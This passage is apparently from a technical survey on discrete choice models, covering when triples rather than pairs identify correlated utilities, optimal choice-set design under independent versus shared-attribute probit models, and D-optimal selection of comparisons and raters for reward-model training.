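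The last stage treats the standard deviations of the three differences as the sides of a triangle with corners A, B and C. This works because A − B plus B − C equals A − C. The cosine of each angle is the correlation between the two differences that meet at that corner, so the correlations determine the angles, and the angles determine the ratios of the standard deviations. In the independent model, the triangle is equilateral. In the correlated model, its angles are 83° at A, 56° at B and 41° at C. The side between A and B is short because their utilities move together. Multiplying each standardized difference by its standard deviation then gives the means.

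With more than three options, overlapping triples are enough to find the standard deviation of every utility difference. The triangles for A, B, C and for A, B, D share the side from A to B, so we can rescale one to match the other, then do the same with other overlapping triples.

The result only partly identifies which utilities are correlated. If the two buses have a correlation of 0.8 and all variances are 1, respondents make the same choices as they would if all three utilities were independent, with variances of 0.2 for each bus and 1.8 for the car. From choices among these three options, an analyst can learn only that the buses' utilities differ less from each other than from the car's. That is enough to predict what people will choose, but any correlation the analyst reports depends partly on a convention. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues require the utilities to sum to zero on every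 occasion. Under that rule, three independent utilities with equal variances appear to have correlations of −0.5.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate every mean and covariance among $n$ options to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses which triples to ask about and succeeds with high probability if the number of rankings is at least about

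$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}}$$

multiplied by a constant and some logarithms. Here $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of every ranking in every triple.

They also prove that the $n^2$ is unavoidable. If some pair of options appears together in fewer than roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions, there are two covariance matrices that no method can reliably distinguish using the answers. Under the logit model, a chain of 19 comparisons can put 20 options on a common scale, but with unrestricted correlations, each of the 190 pairs must appear together in some question. Each triple contains three pairs, so covering them all takes at least 64 of the 1,140 possible triples.

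With six possible rankings, $\gamma$ can be at most 1/6, so the factor of $\gamma^{-24}$ is at least about $5\times10^{18}$, and halving $\gamma$ multiplies it by 17 million. This makes the formula unsuitable for deciding how many answers to collect. It gives a number that is certain to suffice, but the lower bound contains no such factor, so the true requirement may be far smaller. For the commuters, about 330 choices from the triple are enough to separate a bus correlation of 0 from one of 0.5 by two standard errors.

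The dependence on rare rankings still reflects a real problem. If one answer is so bad that raters always put it last, the rankings contain almost no information about how its utility varies with the others'. To measure correlations, experimenters therefore need triples in which every option has a fair chance of winning.

### Tests on sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the idea by giving each model one person's ranking of four options and having it predict which of two other options that person preferred. This tests for correlation because the ranking helps only if a taste for some options predicts a taste for others. They started with simulated respondents whose true utilities they knew. The table shows the median accuracy of logit and correlated probit models trained on pairs, and of a correlated probit model trained on best-of-three choices.

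| Simulated means | Simulated covariances | Logit, pairs | Probit, pairs | Probit, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different | None | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Different | All +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% |

With equal means, the models trained on pairs did no better than guessing, as the theory predicts. With different means, pairs provided a good deal of information about the correlations, though not enough to determine them completely, and in one case the probit trained on pairs matched the one trained on triples. In the third row, where the utilities were uncorrelated, the probit trained on pairs estimated correlations that didn't exist and did worse than the logit.

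The real data came from people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and of films in the MovieLens and Netflix collections. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report 16 comparisons, using different subsets and descriptions of the items. In all 16, the probit trained on triples had a median accuracy one to five percentage points higher than the probit trained on pairs. Its median accuracy matched the simple logit's to the nearest point in 14 comparisons, and was two points higher on one sushi data set and one point lower on a MovieLens subset.

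The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit in every comparison, so most of the gain from using triples only made up for the harm done by fitting correlations to pairs. Because the tests don't include a logit trained on triples, they can't separate the value of modelling correlation from the value of the extra information in a larger choice set.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain over the logit to large differences in the means. If most people prefer one film to another, a model can do well by predicting the popular choice for everyone. The researchers also broke ties in the ratings at random, and no model can predict the result. The one data set with a clear gain was also the only one in which every person had ranked every item.

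The estimated correlations look sensible. The correlation was 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel, and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. The correlations also changed which sushi the models selected for a menu of two. The logit selected two kinds of tuna, the items with the highest mean utilities. The probit trained on triples replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group then found their favourite sushi on the menu.

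A developer choosing a single answer for everyone may lose little by ignoring correlations if the mean utilities are right. Correlations matter more when offering several answers at once, or when predicting what a user will like from that user's earlier choices. None of these tests used answers written by a language model, so it is unknown how large either benefit would be for reward models.

### Mixed populations of raters

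A pool of raters can violate IIA even if every individual obeys it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. Three answers have utilities of 6, 1 and 2 for the first group and 3, 9 and 2 for the second. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the groups are pooled, it in effect ranks answers by their average win rate.

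If only the first two answers are available, the second wins narrowly. When the third is added, the first answer's average win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the three is 62%, and the second's is 55%. The third answer is nobody's favourite, but adding it reverses the order of the other two, even though their mean utilities are still 4.5 and 5.

The developer can't always recover the two groups from pairwise choices alone. Suppose half the raters give three answers utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. The disagreement shows up when raters choose among all three, because the middle answer wins only 12% of the time, instead of the third it would win under indifference.

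This example relies on an exact balance between the groups. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes strict identifiability, which requires the data to determine the parameters in every case, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions with zero volume in the parameter space. Perfectly opposed groups of equal size are such an exception. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) addresses generic identifiability for two Bradley-Terry groups. With $n$ options, the two groups have $2n-1$ unknowns, including their relative size. Three or four options give fewer pair probabilities than unknowns, but five options give ten pair probabilities and nine unknowns. Counting alone therefore doesn't rule out learning about two groups from pairs, although it does rule out learning an unrestricted covariance matrix from them.

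*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a broader result by Qin and colleagues that, when annotators differ, pairs can't identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. How far this applies depends on what the analyst assumes about the distribution, since two groups that each follow a logit model are much simpler than an arbitrary mixture of tastes.

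Larger choice sets give firmer guarantees of identifiability. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) studies two groups that each follow the Plackett-Luce model. This model extends the logit to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best option and then the best of those left. With four or more options, the groups are identifiable from choices among all sets of two, three and four. They are also identifiable from respondents' top two in the full list combined with data on every pair.

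A developer can also get this information by recording who gave each answer. The impossibility theorem for pairs uses only the overall frequency with which each option beats each other option. But if one rater with stable tastes prefers A to B and B to C, those two answers rank all three options. Linked pairs can therefore reveal correlations that come from lasting differences between people, but not those that come from passing moods, because the rater's utilities may have changed between questions. A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has the same limitation if its utilities vary independently between conversations.

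### Whether attributes make pairs sufficient

The impossibility theorem places no restrictions on the covariance matrix. Choice experiments usually describe options by their attributes, which can restrict the covariances enough for pairs to determine them.

McFadden's version of the correlated probit shows how. Each attribute weight is random, with mean $\beta_k$ and variance $\tau_k^2$, and each option also has its own independent noise with variance $s_0^2$. Options with similar attributes then have correlated utilities, because the same random weights apply to both. If the weights vary independently and $z_k$ is the difference between the two options on attribute $k$, then

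$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_k \beta_k z_k}{\sqrt{2s_0^2 + \sum_k \tau_k^2 z_k^2}}\right)$$

The variances now affect pairwise choices in a way the designer can control. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and the shorter one wins 76% of the time when the difference is one unit. If all raters dislike length equally, it should win 92% of the time at two units and 99.8% at four. Now suppose raters differ, with a mean weight of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and $2s_0^2 = 1$. The shorter answer again wins 76% of the time at one unit, but only 81% at two and 83% at four. It can never win more than 84% of the time, because the other 16% of raters prefer long answers. The designer can therefore measure how much raters disagree about length by using pairs with different length gaps.

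When attributes are either present or absent, the designer can't vary the size of the gap, but can instead use pairs that differ in more than one attribute. With two such attributes, a pair can differ in only the first, only the second, both in the same direction, or both in opposite directions. The choice probabilities for these four kinds of pair determine the two means and two variances, provided neither mean is zero.

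With 20 options and 10 attributes, this model has 20 parameters (10 means and 10 variances), while an unrestricted probit has 208. For a reward model with 4,096 features, it has 4,096 variances. Allowing the weights to be correlated with each other would raise that to about 8.4 million variances and covariances.

But pairs still can't reveal the variances if all the mean weights are zero, because the numerator is then zero for every pair and each option wins half the time, however strongly raters disagree. A utility-neutral design assumes zero mean weights, so under its assumption pairs provide no information about the variances. Triples don't have this problem, as the commuters' choices show.

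Sándor and Wedel (2002), in *Profile Construction in Experimental Choice Designs for Mixed Logit Models*, studied designs for estimating both the means and the variances of attribute weights. They used the mixed logit, which has the same random weights but Gumbel noise, and searched for designs with a large determinant for the full information matrix. Some of their designs contained only pairs. The determinant would have been zero for these designs if pairs had left any of the variances undetermined, so pairs can be sufficient in this kind of model. The information depends on both the means and the variances, so the designer has to assume values for both.

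In their simulations, larger sets still gave more precise estimates and held up better when the assumed parameter values were wrong. Designs with sets of three used a third fewer questions than those with pairs, and designs with sets of four used half as many, so respondents saw the same total number of options.

All of this depends on the described attributes accounting for the correlation. Imbens and Wooldridge point out that with random weights, options can be close substitutes only if their observed attributes are close. If an experimenter records only length and politeness, the model will assign no more correlation to the utilities of two near-duplicate answers than to those of two unrelated answers that are equally long and polite.

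## The choice sets that independent and correlated utilities recommend

Correlated utilities change which triples a designer should use. For pairs, the same design is optimal whether or not the utilities are correlated, at least in the cases statisticians have worked out.

Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derived D-optimal designs for the logit model that resemble standard balanced plans, except that one attribute, usually price, is used to move the choice probabilities towards their best values. Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Discrete Choice Experiments*, improved on the published designs, but every choice set in their optimal designs contains options that differ only in price. This research started from that odd recommendation. A shopper who sees the same phone at two prices will take the cheaper one, so the more expensive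 one is wasted, though the logit model predicts that it will sometimes be chosen.

*Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (Graßhoff, Großmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that the optimal design still contains the duplicates when utilities are normally distributed and independent. The duplicates disappear only when options that share an attribute also share the random variation that comes with it.

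### Two models of a shared attribute

In both models, an option's utility is the sum of $K$ contributions, one from each attribute. Each contribution is normal with variance $\sigma_0^2$, so each utility has variance $K\sigma_0^2$. The models differ only when two options in a choice set have the same level of an attribute, for example when two answers are both formal.

Model I is the ordinary independent probit model. It draws the respondent's tastes separately for each option, so their liking for formality may be high for one formal answer and low for another shown at the same time.

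In Model II, a shared level contributes exactly the same utility to both options. It cancels when the respondent compares them, so the random part of the comparison comes only from attributes in which the options differ. If $d$ is the comparison depth, the variance of the utility difference is

$$s^2 = 2K\sigma_0^2 \ \text{ in Model I}, \qquad s^2 = 2d\,\sigma_0^2 \ \text{ in Model II}$$

The correlation between two utilities in Model II is $1-d/K$, the fraction of attributes that the options share. If two answers match on two of three attributes, their utilities have a correlation of 2/3, and the utilities of exact copies have a correlation of 1. The options' attributes determine every correlation, so the model needs no extra parameters. Model II makes the same predictions as McFadden's probit with random attribute weights when all attributes have two levels, the weights have equal variances,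 and the options have no independent noise.

The equal variances limit how well Model II handles the red and blue buses. Suppose seven two-level attributes describe a red bus, a blue bus and a blue car. The buses differ only in color, the car differs from the blue bus in the other six attributes, and all the mean weights are zero. Model II then gives the car 44% of the commuters, the red bus 31% and the blue bus 25%. These shares are closer to the sensible answer than a third each, but the car still gets less than half because the model assumes that commuters' feelings about color vary as much as their feelings about speed.

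For a choice set of any size, under either model, the information matrix is

$$M = \sum_j \frac{1}{p_j}\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial\beta}\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial\beta}^{\!\top}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that option $j$ wins. A question is informative if a small change in the weights would noticeably change the choice probabilities. Graßhoff and colleagues write this as a product of matrices. Their first version of the formula omits an inverse that the later version includes, so anyone implementing it should use the later one.

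### Pairs without a price

Suppose first that the mean weights are all zero, so each option wins half the time. A pair then gives information about an attribute only if the options differ in it, and the amount of information is inversely proportional to $s^2$.

In Model I, $s^2$ is the same for every pair, so the two options should differ in every attribute. A design whose pairs have depth $d$ has efficiency $d/K$. With ten attributes, varying one at a time takes ten times as many questions as varying all ten at once.

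In Model II, every depth from 1 to $K$ is D-optimal, as is any mixture of depths. If each pair differs in only one of ten attributes, each attribute differs in a tenth of the questions, but those questions have a tenth of the noise variance they would have if all ten attributes differed, so the two effects cancel exactly. The result also holds for attributes with more than two levels, as long as they all have the same number of levels.

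A designer who isn't sure which model is right can use pairs that differ in every attribute, since these are optimal under both. But such pairs take more effort to judge. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a protocol for a medical choice experiment, deliberately gives the two treatments some attribute levels in common. It cites earlier evidence that this overlap makes choices more consistent and reduces dropout. Making the questions easier in this way loses information under Model I but not under Model II.

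There is some evidence that noise grows with the number of differences. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes an experiment on the burden of chronic lung disease that used 15 attributes, arranged in groups. In each question, the options were identical on some groups and could differ on others. Letting a group differ made the choices more complex for respondents, which fits Model II's assumption that comparisons with more differences are noisier. However, respondents also gave a group more weight when its attributes could differ. Neither model allows for this, because both keep the mean weights fixed across questions.

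### Pairs with a price or a length

The results are more useful when one attribute can take any value. In a consumer survey, that attribute is usually price. For a language model's answers, it could be length, with shorter answers preferred, so the examples below use length.

Suppose an answer has $K$ two-level attributes as well as its length. The two-level attributes have zero mean weights for now, but the respondent does prefer shorter answers. If $z$ is the difference in mean utility divided by $s$, the pair's information depends on

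$$\lambda(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This function is largest at $z=0$, where each answer wins half the time. The information about each two-level attribute is proportional to $\lambda(z)$. The information about length is proportional to $z^2\lambda(z)$. Multiplying all $K+1$ terms gives a determinant proportional to

$$\lambda(z)^{K+1}\,z^2$$

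The best gap in length maximizes this expression. As the number of other attributes grows, more of the terms are largest when both answers are equally likely to be chosen, so the optimal gap shrinks. The table gives the share of respondents who should pick the shorter answer. The probit figures come from Graßhoff and colleagues, and the logit figures come from replacing $\lambda(z)$ with $p(1-p)$.

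| Two-level attributes | Win rate, probit | Win rate, logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 82% |
| 2 | 83% | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 72% |
| 8 | 71% | 66% |
| 10 | 69% | 65% |
| 50 | 59% | 57% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |

The common advice to make the options equally attractive is therefore wrong here, though less so as attributes are added. The optimum is fairly flat. With one two-level attribute, any win rate between 75% and 95% keeps efficiency above 80%.

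Graßhoff and colleagues first prove that this design is D-optimal in Model I. Its paired options differ in every two-level attribute, all such pairs appear equally often, and every pair has the same length gap. They then prove that the design is also optimal in Model II by comparing a pair of any depth with a full-depth pair, after adjusting the length gap so that both have the same win rate. The two pairs are equally informative about length, and the full-depth pair is at least as informative about everything else. If the respondent's weight on length doesn't fluctuate, all depths are equally informative, as they were without length. If it does fluctuate, length adds noise to every comparison, and full depth is strictly better.

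The third theorem drops the assumption of zero weights. The designer uses length to offset the other attributes, so that every pair has the same win rate. Suppose there is one two-level attribute, whether the answer cites sources, and citing them adds 0.5 to the mean utility. Every extra 100 words subtracts 0.4, and the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1. The target for $z$ is 1.14. If only the first answer cites sources, it is 0.5 ahead and needs another 0.64 from length, so it should be 160 words shorter than the second. If only the second answer cites sources, the first has to be 410 words shorter. In both pairs the first answer should win 87% of the time.

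This design is only locally optimal, but it targets a win rate, which the experimenter can monitor as the choices come in. If the shorter answer wins too often, the next batch can have a smaller gap in length. Economists tried this in Michigan with 60 birdwatchers, who chose between hypothetical sites with different entrance fees. Adjusting the fees during the study made the estimates more precise on average, but in some questions even the highest reasonable fee didn't produce the target win rate. The theorems assume that the price can go as high or as low as necessary, but an answer can't be too short to contain its sources and examples.

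The design that suits both models uses only pairs of options that differ in every attribute. Models I and II make identical predictions for such pairs, so the design gives no evidence about which model is right. To find out, the designer has to include some pairs that share attributes. Suppose there are three attributes, and changing one of them shifts the mean utility by half the standard deviation of a full-depth comparison. If two options differ only in that attribute, the better one should win 69% of the time in Model I and 81% in Model II. Once the other pairs have fixed the scale, about 65 comparisons of this kind would separate those predictions by two standard errors.

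### Triples

The optimal triples differ between the two models. In any triple, at least two of the three options must have the same level of each two-level attribute, so the designer has to decide which options share a level.

Each answer here has three attributes, marked + or −: whether it cites sources, whether it includes an example, and whether its tone is formal. If an attribute varies within the triple, one answer differs from the other two, which adds 1 to the depths of two of the three pairs. So if all three attributes vary, the depths add up to 6, which leaves three patterns. Graßhoff and colleagues computed how well each pattern performs in both models, with and without a length attribute. When they included length, they used the best lengths for each pattern. The Model II column with length is for a sharp response, meaning the respondent's weight on length doesn't fluctuate.

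| Three answers | Depths (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | No length, Model I | No length, Model II | With length, Model I | With length, Model II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++, −−−, −−− | 3, 3, 0 | 100% | 59.3% | **100%** | 54.6% |
| +++, −−−, −−+ | 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 96.7% | 95.5% | **100%** |
| +++, +−−, −+− | 2, 2, 2 | 100% | **100%** | 85.9% | 90.1% |

When the design includes length, the second and third answers in Model I's best triple are identical, with the same attributes and length. This was true for every number of attributes from one to seven. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with the normal therefore does not remove this odd recommendation.

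#### Why independence favours copies

In the best Model I triple, the first answer is short enough to win 73% of the time, and each copy wins 13%. If only one copy were present, the first answer would win 83%. Adding the second copy lowers that by ten percentage points because Model I gives each copy a separate random draw, as if the respondent had read two different answers with the same description.

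The first answer now has to beat the better of two draws. The larger of two independent normal draws has a variance about 32% lower than that of a single draw. The outcome therefore depends less on chance and more on the mean utilities, so each choice gives more information about the weights. In effect, the model assumes that the designer gets a second, independent reading of the same answer.

Copies also put the attribute differences where they are most informative under Model I. The first answer usually wins, so the respondent seldom has to decide between the two less popular ones. In this triple, the comparison between those two would carry less than half the weight of either comparison with the first answer. The best design therefore makes the two less popular answers identical.

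In Model II, the copies' utilities rise and fall together, so adding the second copy doesn't lower the probability that the first answer is chosen. The triple therefore provides exactly as much information as a pair. Making one copy slightly longer adds no information if the response to length is sharp, because the shorter copy then always beats the longer one.

An experimenter can easily test these predictions by showing some respondents the pair and others the triple with the duplicate. The first answer's win rate should fall from 83% with the pair to 73% with the triple under Model I, and stay at 83% under Model II. About 80 choices from the triple would be enough to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

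#### What correlation favours instead

In Model II, the best triple with length consists of two opposites, +++ and −−−, and an answer between them, −−+. The designer makes the middle answer shorter, so that it wins 66% of the time, while the opposites win 16% and 18%.

This works because shared attributes cancel. The middle answer differs from +++ only in its lack of sources and examples, and from −−− only in its tone. The first comparison therefore depends only on how the respondent feels about sources and examples, and the second only on how they feel about tone. The two comparisons are independent, and the middle answer wins them with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.80, so it wins both with probability 0.66. One triple gives nearly as much information as two separate pairs, one for sources and examples and one for tone. It gives slightly less because when +++ or −−− wins, we don't learn whether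 the other would also have beaten the middle answer.

For every number of attributes from two to seven, the best triple follows this pattern, with the middle answer differing from one of the opposites in a single attribute. It matters that the two opposites differ in every attribute, but the exact position of the middle answer hardly matters. With seven attributes, the middle answer can differ from the opposites in six and one, five and two, or four and three attributes, and the efficiencies are all within 0.1% of each other. If the respondent's weight on length fluctuates, the calculations show that the best triple may no longer contain two answers that differ in just one attribute.

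Without a length attribute, the designer can't give the middle answer an advantage. With zero mean weights, it has to be preferred in two independent 50–50 comparisons, so it is chosen only a quarter of the time. The triple +++, +−−, −+− spreads the differences evenly, gives each answer a one-third chance, and does about 3% better. In Model I, all three patterns tie when there is no length attribute. Under indifference, every option is equally likely to be chosen and every comparison has the same noise, so it doesn't matter which pairs contain the differences.

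#### The cost of assuming the wrong model

A designer who doesn't know which model applies can compare the two possible mistakes. For three attributes and length, wrongly assuming correlation requires fewer extra respondents than wrongly assuming independence. If the designer uses the copies, with the lengths that suit Model I, and Model II is true, the formulas give an efficiency of about 54%, so the experiment needs about 86% more respondents. If the designer uses the best Model II triple and Model I is true, the efficiency is about 74%, so the experiment needs about 35% more.

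Choosing the wrong lengths is a bigger risk than choosing the wrong pattern of attributes. The set +++, −−−, −−+ is at least 95.5% efficient in all four columns of the table, but only with different lengths for each model. It is most efficient under Model I when one of the opposites is the favourite, and under Model II when the middle answer is. A short pilot that includes some shared attributes would show which answer to make the favourite.

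Copies can be the worse choice even when shared levels cancel only partly. Let the contributions of two answers that share a level have a correlation $c$ between 0 (Model I) and 1 (Model II). Without length, the balanced triple beats the copies for any $c$ above zero, and at $c=0.5$ the copies are only 78% as efficient. With length, the copies keep a small lead when $c$ is near zero, but by $c=0.5$ the triple with the middle answer is at least 4% better.

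### How many pairs a triple is worth

The choice between pairs and triples also depends on the model. We scale the utilities so that the difference between two options with nothing in common has variance 1. At indifference and without length, the best pair supplies $8/\pi = 2.55$ units of information about each weight in both models. The best triple supplies $9/\pi = 2.86$ in Model I, where utilities are independent, and $27/(2\pi) = 4.30$ in Model II, where shared attributes cancel. These are 1.13 and 1.69 times the information from the best pair.

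The ratio between the two triples is exactly 1.5. In the balanced triple, every pair of answers shares a third of its attributes. The random variation from those shared attributes cancels under Model II but not under Model I. Cancelling it cuts the noise variance by a third and so raises the information by half. Pairs gain nothing from this, because a designer can choose two answers that differ on every attribute.

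A triple gives even less information under the logit model. By Chai and colleagues' formula, a triple is worth 1.33 pairs if the options differ equally in all three comparisons, but a two-level attribute can differ in only two of the three, which reduces the value to 0.89 pairs. So with two-level attributes and indifferent respondents, asking for the best of three gives less information than asking about a well-chosen pair. The distribution of the noise therefore affects whether a third option is worth adding, even when the noise is independent.

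Adding length as an attribute makes triples more useful relative to pairs. With three two-level attributes and length, the best triple is worth 1.42 pairs in Model I and 1.83 in Model II.

If every question costs the same, a triple gives more information for the money than a pair in both probit models. But a respondent has to read three answers instead of two. Without length, a triple gives 25% less information per answer read than a pair in Model I and about 12% more in Model II. With length, it gives about 6% less in Model I and about 22% more in Model II. When answers are long and reading takes most of the time, the case for triples therefore depends on the utilities being correlated.

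Larger sets may also make respondents less careful. Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) review mixed evidence on this in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*. One study found no significant difference in random variation between choices from two options and choices from three. Another found that the variation fell at first as options were added and then rose. In a third, the number of options affected the variation more than any other feature tested except the number of attributes. Because information is inversely proportional to the noise variance, we can calculate how much extra noise would cancel the benefit of a larger set. At indifference, the standard deviation would have to rise by 6% in Model I and 30% in Model II.

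### How far these results reach

Graßhoff and colleagues assume the covariances are known, so their information matrix measures only how precisely an experiment will estimate the mean weights. An experimenter who also wants to estimate the covariances needs the larger information matrix that Sándor and Wedel used, and the best questions may then be different.

The assumption of equal variances is also strong. If raters agree about sources but disagree about tone, pairs that differ only in tone will be noisier than pairs that differ only in sources, so depth alone will no longer determine how noisy a comparison is.

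The proofs are less complete for triples than for pairs. All the results for triples, and those for pairs with a length or price, cover only two-level attributes. For triples without length, Graßhoff and colleagues prove that equal depths are best in Model II when the number of attributes is a multiple of three. They conjecture that depths as equal as possible are best for other numbers, and their calculations confirm this for up to seven attributes. The results for triples with length are numerical, also go up to seven attributes, and assume that one set of length gaps is enough for the whole design. Seven attributes are few for describing written answers, and far fewer than the thousands of features in a reward model.

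They also considered only triples in which every attribute varies, because holding some attributes constant tends to lose information under the logit model. Their formulas imply that this restriction is unnecessary in Model II, at least at indifference and without length. A constant attribute adds no noise, so the designer can vary three attributes at a time in the pattern +++, +−−, −+−, and rotate which three vary, without losing information. With four attributes, this is about 0.4% better than the best triple in their calculations. If Model II is roughly right, a designer with twenty attributes could ask about three at a time, so that respondents don't have to weigh twenty differences at once.

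The choice of questions may also change how people answer, whereas D-optimal design treats the respondent's weights and noise as fixed. For each person in four data sets from choice experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether any set of weights could perfectly predict all of that person's choices. Their results suggest that the experimental design can affect how often this happens. A design's calculated efficiency could therefore differ from the precision it delivers, even if the model of utilities is right for some other set of questions.

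For written answers, the least certain assumption is that a shared label means a shared utility. Two phones of the same color look the same, but two answers labelled "formal" may be formal in different ways, and a rater may like only one of them. In that case $c$ is below 1, and the experimenter would have to estimate it. Exact copies are the one case in which Model II's assumption is almost certainly right and Model I's is almost certainly wrong, because a respondent who sees two identical texts side by side has no reason to value them differently.

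## Optimal design for reward-model comparisons

A reward model that scores responses as a weighted sum of features has the same form as the choice models in the earlier sections. The feature vector from a language model's last layer replaces the list of attributes, and the weights $\eta$ replace $\beta$. If $z$ is the difference between two responses' feature vectors, the logit information formula for a pair applies unchanged. The most useful next comparison is still the one with the largest value of

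$$p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$$

The developer has much less control than a survey designer, who can set a product's price directly, because nobody can write a response to match a chosen feature vector. The developer instead generates many responses, computes their feature vectors and picks pairs from this pool. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, draws on responses from several language models, so it also tracks which models each selection rule favours.

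Choosing which pairs to compare can matter more for estimating utility weights than for predicting choices. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies linear utilities with independent noise. It proves that when the pairs come from an unknown source, estimating the weights can take an impractical number of comparisons, even if respondents never make a mistake. If the learner can choose the pairs, a manageable number is enough, with or without noise. But when respondents make no errors, pairs from an unknown source are enough to predict choices within similar pairs. This suggests that choosing pairs is most valuable when the reward model must score responses unlike those in its training data.

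### What simpler selection rules miss

Two simpler rules use only the reward model's predicted scores. Entropy selection picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Maximum-difference selection picks the pairs with the largest predicted score gap, which concentrates labels on the responses the model rates best and worst.

Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and brevity, with estimated weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The labels so far provide 10 units of information about accuracy but only 1 about brevity. The developer can choose among three pairs:

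| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Predicted win rate | Score without $p(1-p)$ | Increase in the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Very unequal accuracy | 4 | 0 | 99.8% | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Unequal brevity | 0 | 1 | 62% | 1.0 | 24% |

Entropy selection picks the near-copies, whose outcome is uncertain only because they barely differ. Maximum-difference selection picks the second pair, whose outcome is almost certain. The D-optimal rule picks the third, which is uncertain and concerns the weight that the developer knows least about. The fifth column is for a shortcut, used by several of the methods below, that leaves out $p(1-p)$. This shortcut also picks the second pair.

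### Choosing the comparison and the rater

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose which rater to ask as well as which comparison to ask about. In their model, each rater has a consistency $\beta$ for each topic, and prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\eta^\top z)$. A rater with a consistency of zero chooses at random. The algorithm works as follows:

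1. Collect labels for a small, varied set of comparisons and estimate the weights by maximum likelihood.
2. For every available combination of comparison and rater, use the current weights to predict $p$, and calculate the determinant that the information matrix would have after adding that combination.
3. Put the comparison with the largest determinant to the chosen rater.
4. Refit the weights with the new label, update the information from all the earlier comparisons, whose predicted probabilities have now changed, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

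By a standard identity, the best combination is the one with the largest value of $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, which avoids calculating a separate determinant for each combination. In the early rounds there may be too few labels for $M$ to have an inverse, so the algorithm temporarily adds a small constant to the diagonal of $M$.

The most consistent rater isn't always the most informative. Suppose two raters have consistencies of 1 and 2. If two responses differ in utility by 0.5, the second rater's answer carries 3.3 times as much information as the first's. If the responses differ by 2, the first rater's answer carries about 1.5 times as much as the second's, because the second picks the better response 98% of the time and the first 88%. For any comparison, the most informative rater would choose the better response about 92% of the time. The best gap in a single attribute gives the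 same figure, because raising a rater's consistency has the same effect as widening the gap.

Liu and colleagues prove that with enough labels, the algorithm's estimates become as precise as those from the D-optimal design for the true weights. They first tested it on 20 simulated raters, with consistencies drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, using five features, 10,000 candidate comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels. The table compares the algorithm with versions that choose only the comparison or only the rater, and with three other methods. APO is an earlier rule based on uncertainty, and the linear approximation is the shortcut that leaves out $p(1-p)$. The third column gives the number of labels each method needs for the same precision, calculated from the determinants in the paper. The last two columns come from a test on real data, described below.

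| Method | Mean error, simulation | Labels needed, simulation | Mean score on PRISM, batches of 50 | Mean score on PRISM, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses comparison and rater | 1.25 | 1.0 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Chooses comparison only | 1.48 | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Linear approximation, comparison only | 1.84 | 2.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| APO, comparison only | 1.99 | 2.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Chooses rater only | 2.16 | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
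| Random | 3.30 | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing comparisons helped more than choosing raters. Choosing only the rater cut the number of labels by a factor of 2.4, about what we would expect from avoiding the least consistent raters. The linear approximation is most fairly compared with the version that also assigns raters at random, and their errors are 1.84 and 1.48, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because the linear approximation also ignores raters' consistency.

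The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of their reported errors. The five true weights are all 0.5 or −0.5, so guessing zero for every weight would give an error of 1.12, which is lower than the best method's 1.25. The determinants in the same table imply an error of roughly 0.2 for that method, so the reported errors may be on a different scale from the weights.

One run of the simulation took about 1,000 seconds when the algorithm refitted the model after every label, but 28 seconds when it chose comparisons 50 at a time. The error rose slightly, from 1.25 to 1.29. Batches can waste labels because the algorithm scores each candidate separately. Two nearly identical candidates can both score highly, even though the second adds less once the first has a label.

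#### The test on human ratings

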